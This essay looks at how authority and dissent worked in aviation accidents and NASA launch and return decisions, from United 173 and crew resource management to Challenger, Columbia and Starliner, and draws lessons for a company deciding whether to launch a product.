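The second accident happened on 28 December 1978. As United Airlines flight 173 approached Portland, Oregon, the crew felt a thump when the wheels came down, and one of the indicator lights failed to come on. The captain circled for about an hour while he investigated the fault and had the cabin crew prepare the passengers for a rough landing. When he said he wanted about 15 more minutes, the flight engineer replied, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." The first engine failed about a quarter of an hour later. The aircraft crashed in a suburb short of the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

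The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the captain had failed to monitor the fuel properly or respond to his crew's warnings about it. It also criticised the other two, who either did not grasp how little time was left or did not make this clear to the captain. They had mentioned fuel several times, but nobody told him that he had to land immediately.

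The two accidents have become standard examples of unchecked authority, and both captains had colleagues who knew or suspected what was wrong. But investigators seldom write reports about flights on which a captain correctly overruled a worried colleague, so the two accidents can't be used to judge how often captains should give way, or whether another decision rule would have done better. If the United crew had needed a consensus before landing, they might have run out of fuel even sooner.

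### Experiments in simulators

In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (Ruffell Smith, 1979), airline crews flew a complete simulated journey with an easy part and a hard part. In the hard part, an engine problem forced them to change their plans. Crews made more errors on average when the workload was higher, but the number varied widely between crews. Errors did not follow the rise in the pilots' heart rates, so stress alone did not explain which crews made the most.

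Ruffell Smith also timed how long captains took to decide to shut down the failing engine. Captains who were flying took longer than those who were monitoring. A likely reason is that flying used up some of the attention they needed for the decision.

In 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen reported on trials at a large airline that tested whether first officers would take over from an incapacitated captain. During the final approach, in simulated bad weather, captains secretly pretended to become incapacitated. They stopped responding properly but did not slump over the controls. In about a quarter of the trials, the first officer did not take control in time and the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Nobody had threatened these first officers or ordered them to keep quiet. They had apparently not realised, or not quite believed, that the captain was no longer in command.

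ICAO's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* describes a later, much larger study, reported in 1984 by the medical director of a major British airline. Instructors staged more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical moments during routine simulator checks, and in 500 of them the crew had to deal with another major failure at the same time. Partly from this work, aviation doctors now commonly assume that about one in 100 incapacitations at a critical point in a two-pilot flight would end in a crash, which is far lower than one in four. Pilots in the later trials may have had more training in what to look for, although the trials also differed in other ways.

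In a more recent experiment, described by Becker and Ayton, Behrend and Dehais (2020) put 62 airline pilots into a simulated approach with a tailwind that called for a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. Only about half the pilots did so. Captains and first officers who were flying made similar decisions, but among the pilots who were monitoring, captains were significantly more likely than first officers to start a go-around. First officers seemed less willing to abandon the captain's landing than their own.

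### Who was flying

Accident records suggest that this reluctance also matters outside the simulator. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The captain was flying in 30 of them (81 per cent), although captains fly only about half of all flights.

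Captains may take the harder flights. Some airlines require the captain to handle landings in poor visibility, and some captains choose to take the controls in bad weather. The captain also normally steers the plane on the ground. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which the weather played a part, a serious error occurred during taxiing, or the captain had taken over partway through. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15.

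If captains and first officers were equally likely to be flying, a result at least this skewed towards captains would occur by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time. If captains flew 60 per cent of such flights, it would occur nearly 3 per cent of the time. The NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from the figure, which was cautious but reasonable with 15 accidents.

It drew firmer conclusions about the crews' errors. It identified 302, of which 70 were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and in 53 of the 70 the original mistake had helped cause the crash. Bad decisions were especially likely to go unchallenged, making up 22 per cent of the original errors but 40 per cent of those that nobody questioned.

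Most of the bad decisions captains made while flying were failures to act, and the most common was failing to abandon an approach. The NTSB suggests that first officers may find this harder to challenge than a plain mistake such as a forgotten switch, because the captain may still be about to correct it and there is no obvious moment to speak. Questioning the decision can also seem like questioning the captain's authority. It is unclear from the records how often first officers missed the error and how often they saw it but kept quiet.

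The pilots were also unusually unfamiliar with each other. In seven of the 16 accidents with the relevant records, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. At four airlines that supplied comparison figures, this would have been true of only 3 to 11 per cent of flights. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. It is hard for an inexperienced first officer to challenge a superior they have just met, even over a serious mistake.

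Becker and Ayton collected a much larger sample of accidents and dangerous incidents around the world from 2000 to 2020, leaving out those caused purely by technical faults. The captain was flying in 597, or 71 per cent, of the 841 cases in which they could tell who was flying. For fatal events the figure was 80 per cent.

The researchers checked whether captains and first officers share the flying equally by looking at collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should not depend on who has the controls. The captain was flying in 14 of these cases and the first officer in 16. Thirty cases are too few for a precise estimate, and are compatible with captains flying anywhere from about 28 to 66 per cent of the time. The test also can't show whether captains take the more difficult flights, because wildlife collisions happen on easy flights as well.

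The result also depends on how the researchers classified events. When the captain took over shortly before a crash, they usually counted the captain as the flying pilot. When they counted the other pilot instead in every such case, the captain's share fell to 58 per cent, which could be the normal share, judging by the bird strikes. They could not identify the flying pilot in nearly two-thirds of the events that met their other criteria.

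Other studies have found similar results. Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Command and Control*, reviewed 18 studies, 16 of which found that crew performance depended on who was flying. They suggest three reasons. A captain who is flying has less attention left for the wider situation, a first officer has less experience to draw on when monitoring, and a first officer may hesitate to correct a superior. The simulator experiments, in which everyone faced the same flight, support the first and third reasons. The effect is therefore probably real, but the accident figures probably exaggerate it. To measure it properly, researchers would need to compare accidents with ordinary flights in similar weather, at similar airports and with similar crews.

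If the effect is real, a commander may perform better when someone else does the hands-on work. Flight Safety Foundation, reporting on the review, notes that ship captains, control-room supervisors and military commanders often work this way. Software companies separate the incident commander from the engineer making the repair for a similar reason. At least one European airline had its first officers fly the descent and approach so the captain could supervise until the decision to land.

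Most captains seem to take the controls themselves when they are worried. Becker and Ayton's sample included 55 events with an announced change of control, and in 52 of them the captain took over from the first officer. Becker and Ayton suggest that airlines consider having the captain monitor on every flight, but acknowledge that captains who never flew might lose the skill. A captain who is monitoring can also lose track of the situation. On United 173 the first officer was flying, which left the captain free to watch the fuel, but he became absorbed in the landing gear.

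### How crew resource management works

After the accidents of the 1970s, airlines began teaching crews how to share information and question one another. The training, called crew resource management (CRM), grew out of work at NASA, and United was one of the first airlines to adopt it. International standards made it mandatory for airline pilots in 1995. CRM leaves the captain in command but gives the other crew members a way to influence decisions and, in a few circumstances, to stop something themselves.

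Before an approach, the flying pilot briefs the other pilot on the planned speeds and heights, the likely problems and the conditions under which they will abandon the landing. In *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990), a retired American Airlines captain explains that this briefing gives the other pilot a standard to judge the flying by. If they have agreed to go around unless the aircraft is stable at 500 feet, the first officer only needs to point out that it isn't, because they already settled how much risk to accept when neither was in a hurry.

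The monitoring pilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what the flying pilot said it would do. In 2003, American regulators changed the name of this role from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", to describe the work the pilot should be doing.

When something looks wrong, the monitoring pilot challenges it in increasingly forceful steps, which many pilots learn as probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning. If the captain is approaching a short, wet runway much too fast, the first officer might begin by asking, "Are you happy with the speed?" If the captain does nothing, the first officer can say that they are 20 knots too fast, then that they will run off the end of the runway unless they go around, and finally just "Go around". Each step is harder to misunderstand than the one before, but the flight engineer at Tenerife did not go beyond the first.

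Long before CRM, American Airlines required first officers to tell the captain immediately if they thought the aircraft was in danger. By 1990, this rule had been in its procedures for more than 25 years. The captain could disregard the advice, "such is his command privilege", but the first officer had to keep giving it, however often the captain ignored it. Besco points out that the rule protected first officers from reprisals and prevented captains from ordering them to be quiet. The battery company could adopt almost the same rule for its reviewers without giving any of them a veto.

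If the challenge fails, the monitoring pilot may have to take over. A captain does this by saying "I have control", and the first officer lets go. Besco complained in 1990 that first officers had no equally accepted way to take control from a captain, and that pilots should not have to fight over the controls. Many airlines now tell pilots to assume that a colleague who fails to respond to two successive challenges is incapacitated. The first officer then does not have to work out, with little time left, whether the captain is ill or merely stubborn.

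Training pilots to take control from each other has lagged behind training them to communicate. Becker and Ayton note that European rules required takeover training only for captains who train others. US guidance from 2022 was the first to call for pilots of every rank to practise taking control and responding properly when someone takes it from them. Procedures also require the flying pilot, in some phases of flight, to keep their hands near the controls in case the autopilot makes a mistake, but they don't require the monitoring pilot to do the same in case the flying pilot makes one.

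The NTSB wanted first officers to practise catching mistakes, and suggested that the flying pilot in a simulator session sometimes make a deliberate error. Half of the first officers it studied had crashed before completing a year in the job, so it also wanted them to have this practice before they started.

### Whether the training prevents accidents

The evidence that CRM changes behaviour is fairly good. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001) and found that pilots generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators afterwards. They could not establish whether it made flying safer. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 studies and found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but too few studies had measured accidents to show whether it reduced them.

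It is hard to tell whether crew resource management (CRM) training prevents accidents, partly because accidents are so rare. An airline would need many years of flights to detect even a large improvement, and no regulator would now let half the airlines go without training so that researchers could compare them. The fatal accident rate fell from around three per million flights in the 1960s to less than one by 1990 and less than 0.5 after 2000. But much of that fall came before most pilots had any CRM training, and aircraft, engines and warning systems improved over the same period.

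Individual accidents can support either side. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems over Iowa, leaving the crew with almost no control except through engine power. An off-duty instructor on board worked the throttles while the captain coordinated the crew, and 184 of the 296 people survived. The captain credited crew resource management (CRM). In 1997 GAO, the US government's audit agency, reported that pilots had not used CRM principles correctly in about 15 major-airline accidents between 1983 and 1995. In one of these, at Charlotte in 1994, the captain gave a wrong order during a sudden change of wind and the first officer obeyed it without question.

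Becker and Ayton argue that the training has failed to prevent bad teamwork. They judged that teamwork had contributed to 87.5 per cent of the events they could assess, and found that the share of events in which the captain was flying had risen between 2000 and 2020. The 87.5 per cent figure relied heavily on the judgment of one author, an airline pilot who knew that each flight had gone wrong. A second expert, who also knew this, checked a small sample and mostly agreed with him.

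The rising share does not show that the training failed either. Suppose accidents with the captain flying fell from 60 a year to 35, while accidents with the first officer flying fell from 40 to 15. The captain's share would rise from 60 to 70 per cent, although flying had become much safer whichever pilot was flying. The imbalance remained after two decades of training, but we cannot tell from these figures how many accidents there would have been without that training.

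The training also wears off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has warned that pilots tend to return to their old attitudes unless the airline keeps reinforcing the new ones. A company that sends its reviewers on a one-day course about speaking up will probably see the same decline.

### Abandoning a landing

A first officer generally cannot overrule the captain on where to fly or how to deal with a fault. But under most airlines' procedures, either pilot can call for a go-around, and whoever is flying, including the captain, must climb away before discussing the reasons.

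This gives the first officer the right to stop the landing but does not transfer command. Once the aircraft is climbing, the captain decides whether to try again, wait for better weather or go to another airport. A first officer who thinks the approach is fine cannot insist on landing when the captain wants to go around, so in effect the aircraft lands only if both pilots are willing to continue.

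The arrangement makes sense because continuing a bad approach can destroy the aircraft, while an unnecessary go-around usually just uses some fuel and delays the landing by perhaps 15 minutes. A go-around has dangers of its own, particularly if the crew are surprised or short of fuel, so airlines train for it. But in normal conditions it takes the aircraft away from the ground and gives the crew time to think.

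Stopping a take-off is easy at low speed, but at high speed the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, and an unnecessary stop can turn a minor fault into an accident. Many airlines therefore reserve the decision to stop for the captain, even when the first officer is flying, though the first officer should still call out what is wrong.

That rule can be dangerous when a captain doesn't act on a first officer's warning. In January 1982 an Air Florida jet took off from Washington in snow with ice on its wings and engine instruments that gave false readings. The first officer, who was flying, said several times that something wasn't right, starting early in the take-off, when stopping would still have been fairly safe. The captain did not stop the take-off, and the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. So a company that wants to give junior staff the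 power to stop something has to consider how safe it would be to stop, which can change from one minute to the next.

Pilots don't use the right to stop a landing as often as the rules require. In their 2017 report on the *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis found that crews went around on only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Nearly all the others ended in a safe landing. This may be part of the problem, because each safe landing leaves the crew thinking that the limit was too strict. First officers who call for a go-around will also usually seem overcautious afterwards, because the landing would probably have been safe.

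In ten of the accidents the NTSB examined, captains failed to go around a total of 16 times, including at fixed points where the aircraft was plainly outside the airline's limits. A written right to stop therefore does little unless colleagues expect people to use it and nobody criticises them for a false alarm. Other hazardous industries that let junior staff halt work face the same reluctance.

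### Air France 447

Some accidents happen because the crew are unsure who is in control. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, as is normal on a long flight, leaving two first officers in the cockpit. According to the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, he had not said explicitly how they should divide the work and had only implied that the less experienced of the two, who was flying, would act as his deputy.

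Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute. To recover, somebody needed to push the nose down and keep it there.

About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the other first officer said he was taking the controls and took them. His colleague took them back almost at once without saying anything. The two pilots' sidesticks on this aircraft are not connected, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing, and when both move their sticks the computer adds the movements together. The captain returned seconds later but did not take a pilot's seat or clearly assign the controls to anyone. The flying pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent,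 and the other two seem to have understood this only near the end. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

Clear command might not have saved the aircraft, because none of the three pilots appears to have recognised the stall. The BEA also criticised the pilots' training, the way the warning behaved and the lack of a clear display of the problem. But while two pilots were each partly in control, neither could properly test how the aircraft responded to his own actions. Becker and Ayton found 22 events in which two pilots pushed the controls in opposite directions, so the confusion was not unique to this crew.

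The Air France crew needed the rule that software companies use during an outage, that nobody takes command without announcing it. A company with a single decision-maker should name a deputy before that person goes on holiday, and announce when authority passes between them. Otherwise, if the battery company's head of product left on Friday, two managers might each assume that the other would decide about Monday.

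### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed smaller crews because two pilots can get in each other's way and computers now do much of the flying. One version would keep two pilots on board but leave one alone at the controls during the cruise while the other slept. Another would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

Aviation has reduced its crews successfully before. The aircraft at Tenerife and Portland had flight engineers, whom later designs replaced with automatic systems, and accident rates continued to fall. In both accidents the engineer raised the crucial concern but the captain didn't heed it, so having more people in the cockpit evidently doesn't always make it safer.

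Going from two pilots to one leaves nobody to check the remaining pilot. In a NASA simulator study, Randall Bailey and colleagues (2017) had airline pilots handle flights with and without a second pilot. Pilots flying alone had a higher workload and thought the flights were less safe, particularly when systems failed. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency examined the proposal to leave only one pilot at the controls during cruise. It concluded that with current cockpit designs, nobody could adequately show that this would be as safe as having two. The risks it identified included the loss of cross-checking, a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, and the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken up.

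A lone pilot may also intend harm. In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Technology may eventually deal with some of these problems, and an automatic system could in principle challenge a pilot regardless of rank. For now, the evidence supports keeping a second qualified person beside the commander, even though only one of them is in command.

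### Before departure

The captain has the most authority in the air. Before departure, large scheduled airlines in the United States require both the captain and a dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, to sign the release. They may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. If either thinks it can't go ahead safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or replan it. The airline also has an accountable executive, but that person does not direct the aircraft from the ground during the flight.

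The difference exists because an aircraft at the gate is already in a safe state, so a disagreement between the captain and dispatcher only delays the flight. Once the aircraft is airborne, it keeps burning fuel while they disagree, so someone must be able to settle the matter.

Aviation therefore gives good reasons for having one commander when a decision is urgent, provided that the others have a duty to speak up and can halt the few things that are safe to halt. It gives much less support for letting one person at a company approve a dangerous product against the advice of the only reviewer who tested it. The decision to launch the battery on Monday is closer to a departure than to an emergency in flight, because the lorries are still at the warehouse. An airline would need two signatures before a departure.

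## Launch and return decisions at NASA

A space launch resembles the battery company's decision more than an airline departure does. Engineers from several organisations have prepared one vehicle for months, postponing the launch costs money, and nobody can call it off once the solid-fuel boosters light. NASA, the US space agency, requires a series of written approvals and then a quick poll of named specialists before one person makes the final decision.

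### Reviews, polls and rules

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes four levels of approval for a space shuttle launch, from Level IV up to Level I. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates at Level III, and the manager of the shuttle programme reviewed them at Level II. The head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. From 48 hours before launch until the crew left the shuttle after landing, a Mission Management Team handled any new issues.

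NASA holds a go/no-go poll in the last minutes of the countdown. An official calls each position in turn, such as propulsion, guidance or weather, and the person in that position answers "go" or "no-go" for that system alone. A "no-go" holds the countdown until somebody resolves the problem, so each specialist has a veto over a narrow subject. The launch director needs the Mission Management Team's consent to launch, and can still refuse when every answer is "go".

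Launch commit criteria, written long before launch day, set limits on conditions such as wind and temperature. If conditions are outside those limits, the launch stops unless managers formally waive the limit. A few criteria are only advisory and require a discussion rather than a stop.

Once the rocket clears the tower, authority passes to a flight director in Houston, who may take any action needed for the crew's safety without first asking management. Flight rules are written in advance so the director doesn't have to work everything out under pressure. Less than two weeks before Apollo 11 launched in 1969, a guidance officer called off a simulated Moon landing because of an unfamiliar computer alarm, and the instructors told him afterwards that he could have continued. Flight director Gene Kranz had the team make a list of which alarms required an abort. When a similar alarm sounded during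 the real descent, an engineer recognised it from the list and Kranz continued the landing.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. The overnight forecast was in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C), which worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), black soot had got past the first of two rings.

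That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, asked Thiokol's programme manager, Joe Kilminster, for a recommendation. Kilminster would not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point Thiokol was in effect vetoing the launch.

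Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the criterion might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. He was partly right, since rules are useful in part because people write them before they badly want to launch. But the shuttle had never flown in such cold, and the existing rules didn't address whether it could.

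Someone also mentioned that a launch at 75°F had produced soot. Boisjoly had inspected the hardware from both flights and said the soot was much worse on the cold flight, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't.

Kilminster asked for five minutes, but Thiokol muted its line for about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. The engineer Arnie Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the two of them made the decision with Kilminster and one other manager. Nobody polled the engineers, and Boisjoly testified that none of them had spoken in favour of launching.

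Lund later said he changed his mind because Thiokol, which had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, found itself that evening trying to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, because five of Challenger's six joints of this kind held even that day. A launch should go ahead only if disaster is unlikely, but requiring proof of disaster makes launching the default.

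When the line reopened, Kilminster read out the case for launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody did. Boisjoly had already given his view and believed managers were entitled to hear engineers and then decide, which is roughly what Amazon means by "disagree and commit". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, had kept arguing while the line was muted and continued after the call, until the NASA managers told him it was not his concern.

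### What the people in charge never heard

Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, all testified that they did not know Thiokol had objected. Early in the evening, one Marshall manager had suggested that somebody warn Aldrich, but Reinartz decided against it. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich shortly before midnight to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but he did not mention the O-rings. In his view, the project had resolved the question at its own level and no rule required a waiver.

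Reinartz and Mulloy had told Marshall's director, William Lucas, at about seven in the evening that some people at Thiokol were concerned about the seals in the cold. At five the next morning they told him the matter was settled. Lucas was outside the launch chain and passed nothing on.

In July 1985, after an earlier flight came back with a damaged seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches. Mulloy had the power to waive it and did so for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

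On the morning of the launch, a different contractor's concerns did reach Aldrich. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch pad could fly up and damage the heat shield. The head of its shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. In the meeting, they said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich understood this to mean that the ice added a small risk and that Rockwell was not asking NASA to stop the launch. The commission judged Rockwell's advice ambiguous and also criticised NASA for seeming to want proof of danger. The ice did not cause the accident. One commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, said that "maybe" is not an answer when the question is go or no-go. A proper poll would at least have forced Rockwell to choose between go and no-go.

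Challenger launched at 11:38 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. People say such things sincerely after a disaster, and Mulloy might have persuaded Aldrich and Thomas to launch anyway, as he had persuaded Thiokol, but he never had to make the case to them.

### Getting used to damage

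The usual story of Challenger, that managers overruled engineers who knew better, is close to Boisjoly's own. *Ethical Decisions* calls the discussion Thiokol held with the teleconference muted an "unethical decision-making forum". The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book at the centre of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that the managers largely followed the rules. The seals were not supposed to suffer any damage. When they did, engineers and managers studied it together and decided that enough margin remained. The engineers who objected in January 1986 had taken part in this process for years. Each time, the next safe flight seemed to confirm the decision, and slightly worse damage then looked like a small step from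 what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Much of the testimony to the Rogers Commission supports Vaughan. Boisjoly explained to the inquiry why he had been comfortable flying with the joint in ordinary weather. The booster project had stopped classifying and logging O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and later readiness reviews mentioned further cases only as being of no concern. Long habit may have made the engineers' warning seem weak, but Vaughan's theory explains less well why four managers decided without the engineers during the half-hour with the line muted.

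The warning also seemed weaker than it was. People on the call compared only the flights with damaged seals, and noticed damage in both cold and warm weather. When investigators later included the undamaged flights, they found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3 per cent, although choosing the cut-off after seeing the data makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Unlike participants in the experiments on unshared information, the people on the call had access to the relevant facts but did not compare them.

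### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Foam had fallen off during earlier launches too, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights.

This time NASA had more than two weeks to investigate. Engineers wanted military photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, cancelled one request after finding nobody who would say it was a formal requirement. Rodney Rocha, an engineer, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it. The engineers again had to show that there was danger, but they needed the photographs to do so. Another shuttle might have been able to rescue the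 crew if NASA had discovered the hole early.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the attitudes and decisions of the shuttle's managers and engineers "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic in nature". It had expected NASA to have replaced the feeble safety system of 1986 with a vigorous one. Instead, PBS (2003) reported, the board found no system of checks and balances, and it thought the agency's culture depended on senior managers supporting junior staff who point out problems.

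The schedule had made this harder. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, employees told the board about the pressure to meet a deadline of 19 February 2004. NASA had promised Congress to launch a section of the space station that day, and treating falling foam as a serious hazard would have put the date at risk.

The board recommended moving some decisions from the people responsible for the schedule to an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would verify launch readiness, oversee requests for waivers and decide what counts as an anomaly. Spaceflight Now reported that the authority was to have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost". Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this arrangement, the authority would have overseen decisions like Mulloy's in 1985 to waive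 the constraint on his own boosters.

### Technical authority and formal dissent

NASA responded by creating technical authorities, individuals appointed at several levels who oversee a programme independently of its manager. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three kinds: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. When a decision leaves residual risk to people, the relevant technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the astronauts, or someone who speaks for them, must consent to take it. The programme manager then formally accepts it. Sign-off is therefore joint and includes the people at risk, which a battery company would find hard to arrange for its customers' neighbours.

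The authorities are not completely independent. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, which explains an earlier version of the rules, says that nobody can grade their own work, but it also gives the programme manager a say in appointing some of the engineers who do the grading. NASA also has standing review boards, which include experts from inside and outside the agency, according to its inspector general (NASA OIG, 2025). Like the advisory safety groups at AI companies, these boards make recommendations and leave the decision to senior managers.

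Someone who still disagrees can file a formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to settle promptly. The dissent can rise level by level to the Administrator, the head of the agency. Preferring another option does not qualify. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, which describes the older version of the process, also rules out "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." The dissenter must have a sound rationale and ask for the process by name.

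Under this process, a dissent from Boisjoly would have gone to managers above Mulloy and Reinartz. But a manager may proceed at risk while the dissent is still being decided, which would worry me if I were flying. This does little harm in a dispute about a design drawing, but it makes a dissent about a launch pointless.

NASA tested the arrangement in June 2006. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both declared "no-go" for the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off part of the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch after hearing their objections. Neither man then tried to stop it, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait on the space station for a rescue. Discovery came home safely, though that is little evidence of whether Griffin was right. Unlike Aldrich, however, he knew who objected and why when he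 made his decision.

### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore, to the International Space Station for a planned visit of about eight days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move towards the station. Controllers and crew recovered four thrusters and docked. NASA's investigators later praised the decision to dock, because backing away might have been more dangerous.

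NASA took eleven weeks to decide how to bring the astronauts home. Tests showed that a Teflon part swelled in the heat and blocked the flow of propellant, but engineers could not predict how much use the thrusters could withstand. The astronauts were safe where they were, and a SpaceX capsule could collect them later. On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that officials described the decision as unanimous and the discussions as tense but not heated. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, had said beforehand that he was "hyper-focused" on preventing organisational silence, even if that slowed things down.

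Starliner landed in September, and officials said a crew would have survived. They were right, but the margin was smaller than their statement suggested. One of the capsule's own thrusters failed during the descent, and NASA's investigation found that losing the remaining backup would have killed anyone on board, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

The investigation report that NASA released in February 2026, based on 66 interviews about how the agency made its decisions, gives a much less flattering picture of the summer's meetings. "There was yelling in meetings," one person told the investigators. Nobody published an agenda, so people went to every meeting in case it decided the crew's return.

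The Starliner investigation report found that overlap between NASA's commercial crew programme, its space station programme and Boeing "led to unclear governance", according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). NASA's outside safety panel had already noticed this problem. The Spokesman-Review reported that Boeing ran the mission management team that first assessed the data and a NASA board then asked for more analysis, but the relationship between the two groups was ambiguous. The panel also could not tell how the decision to waive a requirement for backup thrusters was made. Panel member and former astronaut Charlie Precourt argued in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that formally declaring a mishap after docking would have made it clear much sooner who owned the risk.

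The report criticises leadership at greater length. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes a passage saying that managers at Boeing and in the commercial crew programme kept signalling that they were ready to bring the astronauts home in Starliner. The technical authorities felt ignored, and others in NASA had to intervene to get more data analysed. People thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

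Some interviewees traced this to the leaders' years on the shuttle program. Shuttle crews often had nowhere to wait and no other way home, so leaders had to accept the risk of re-entry. Starliner's crew could wait on the space station and return on another spacecraft. Some people also felt, as Lund had in 1986, that they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe.

The pressure to launch began long before Starliner's crewed flight. NASA wanted two companies able to carry its astronauts, and The Space Review reports that witnesses believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving the underlying heat problem.

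The formal dissent process was of little use for most of the summer. Officials said in August that there was no decision yet, so there was nothing to dissent from. But a group can drift towards an answer for weeks before anyone announces it, and by then the sceptics may have stopped arguing.

The interviewees knew how badly the Starliner mission had gone, and the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, was criticising his predecessors' work when he presented the report. Still, several people mentioned the shouting without being asked. NASA seems to have reached a good decision through a bad process, and it helped that waiting was safe. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found in June 2026 that the agency had taken 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, and that Starliner was unlikely to be approved for regular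 crewed flights before 2027.

### Rule or information

These cases look alike from a distance, but the decision rule was at fault in only some of them.

| Decision | Final say | What the decider lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, cold seals | Moore, Aldrich and Thomas | Any word of Thiokol's objection |
| Challenger, ice | Aldrich | A clear "no-go" from Rockwell |
| Columbia, damaged wing | Mission Management Team | Photographs it had not pursued |
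| Discovery, 2006 | Griffin | Nothing obvious; he heard both objections |
| Starliner's return | NASA's leadership, after weeks of confusion | Agreement on who owned the risk |

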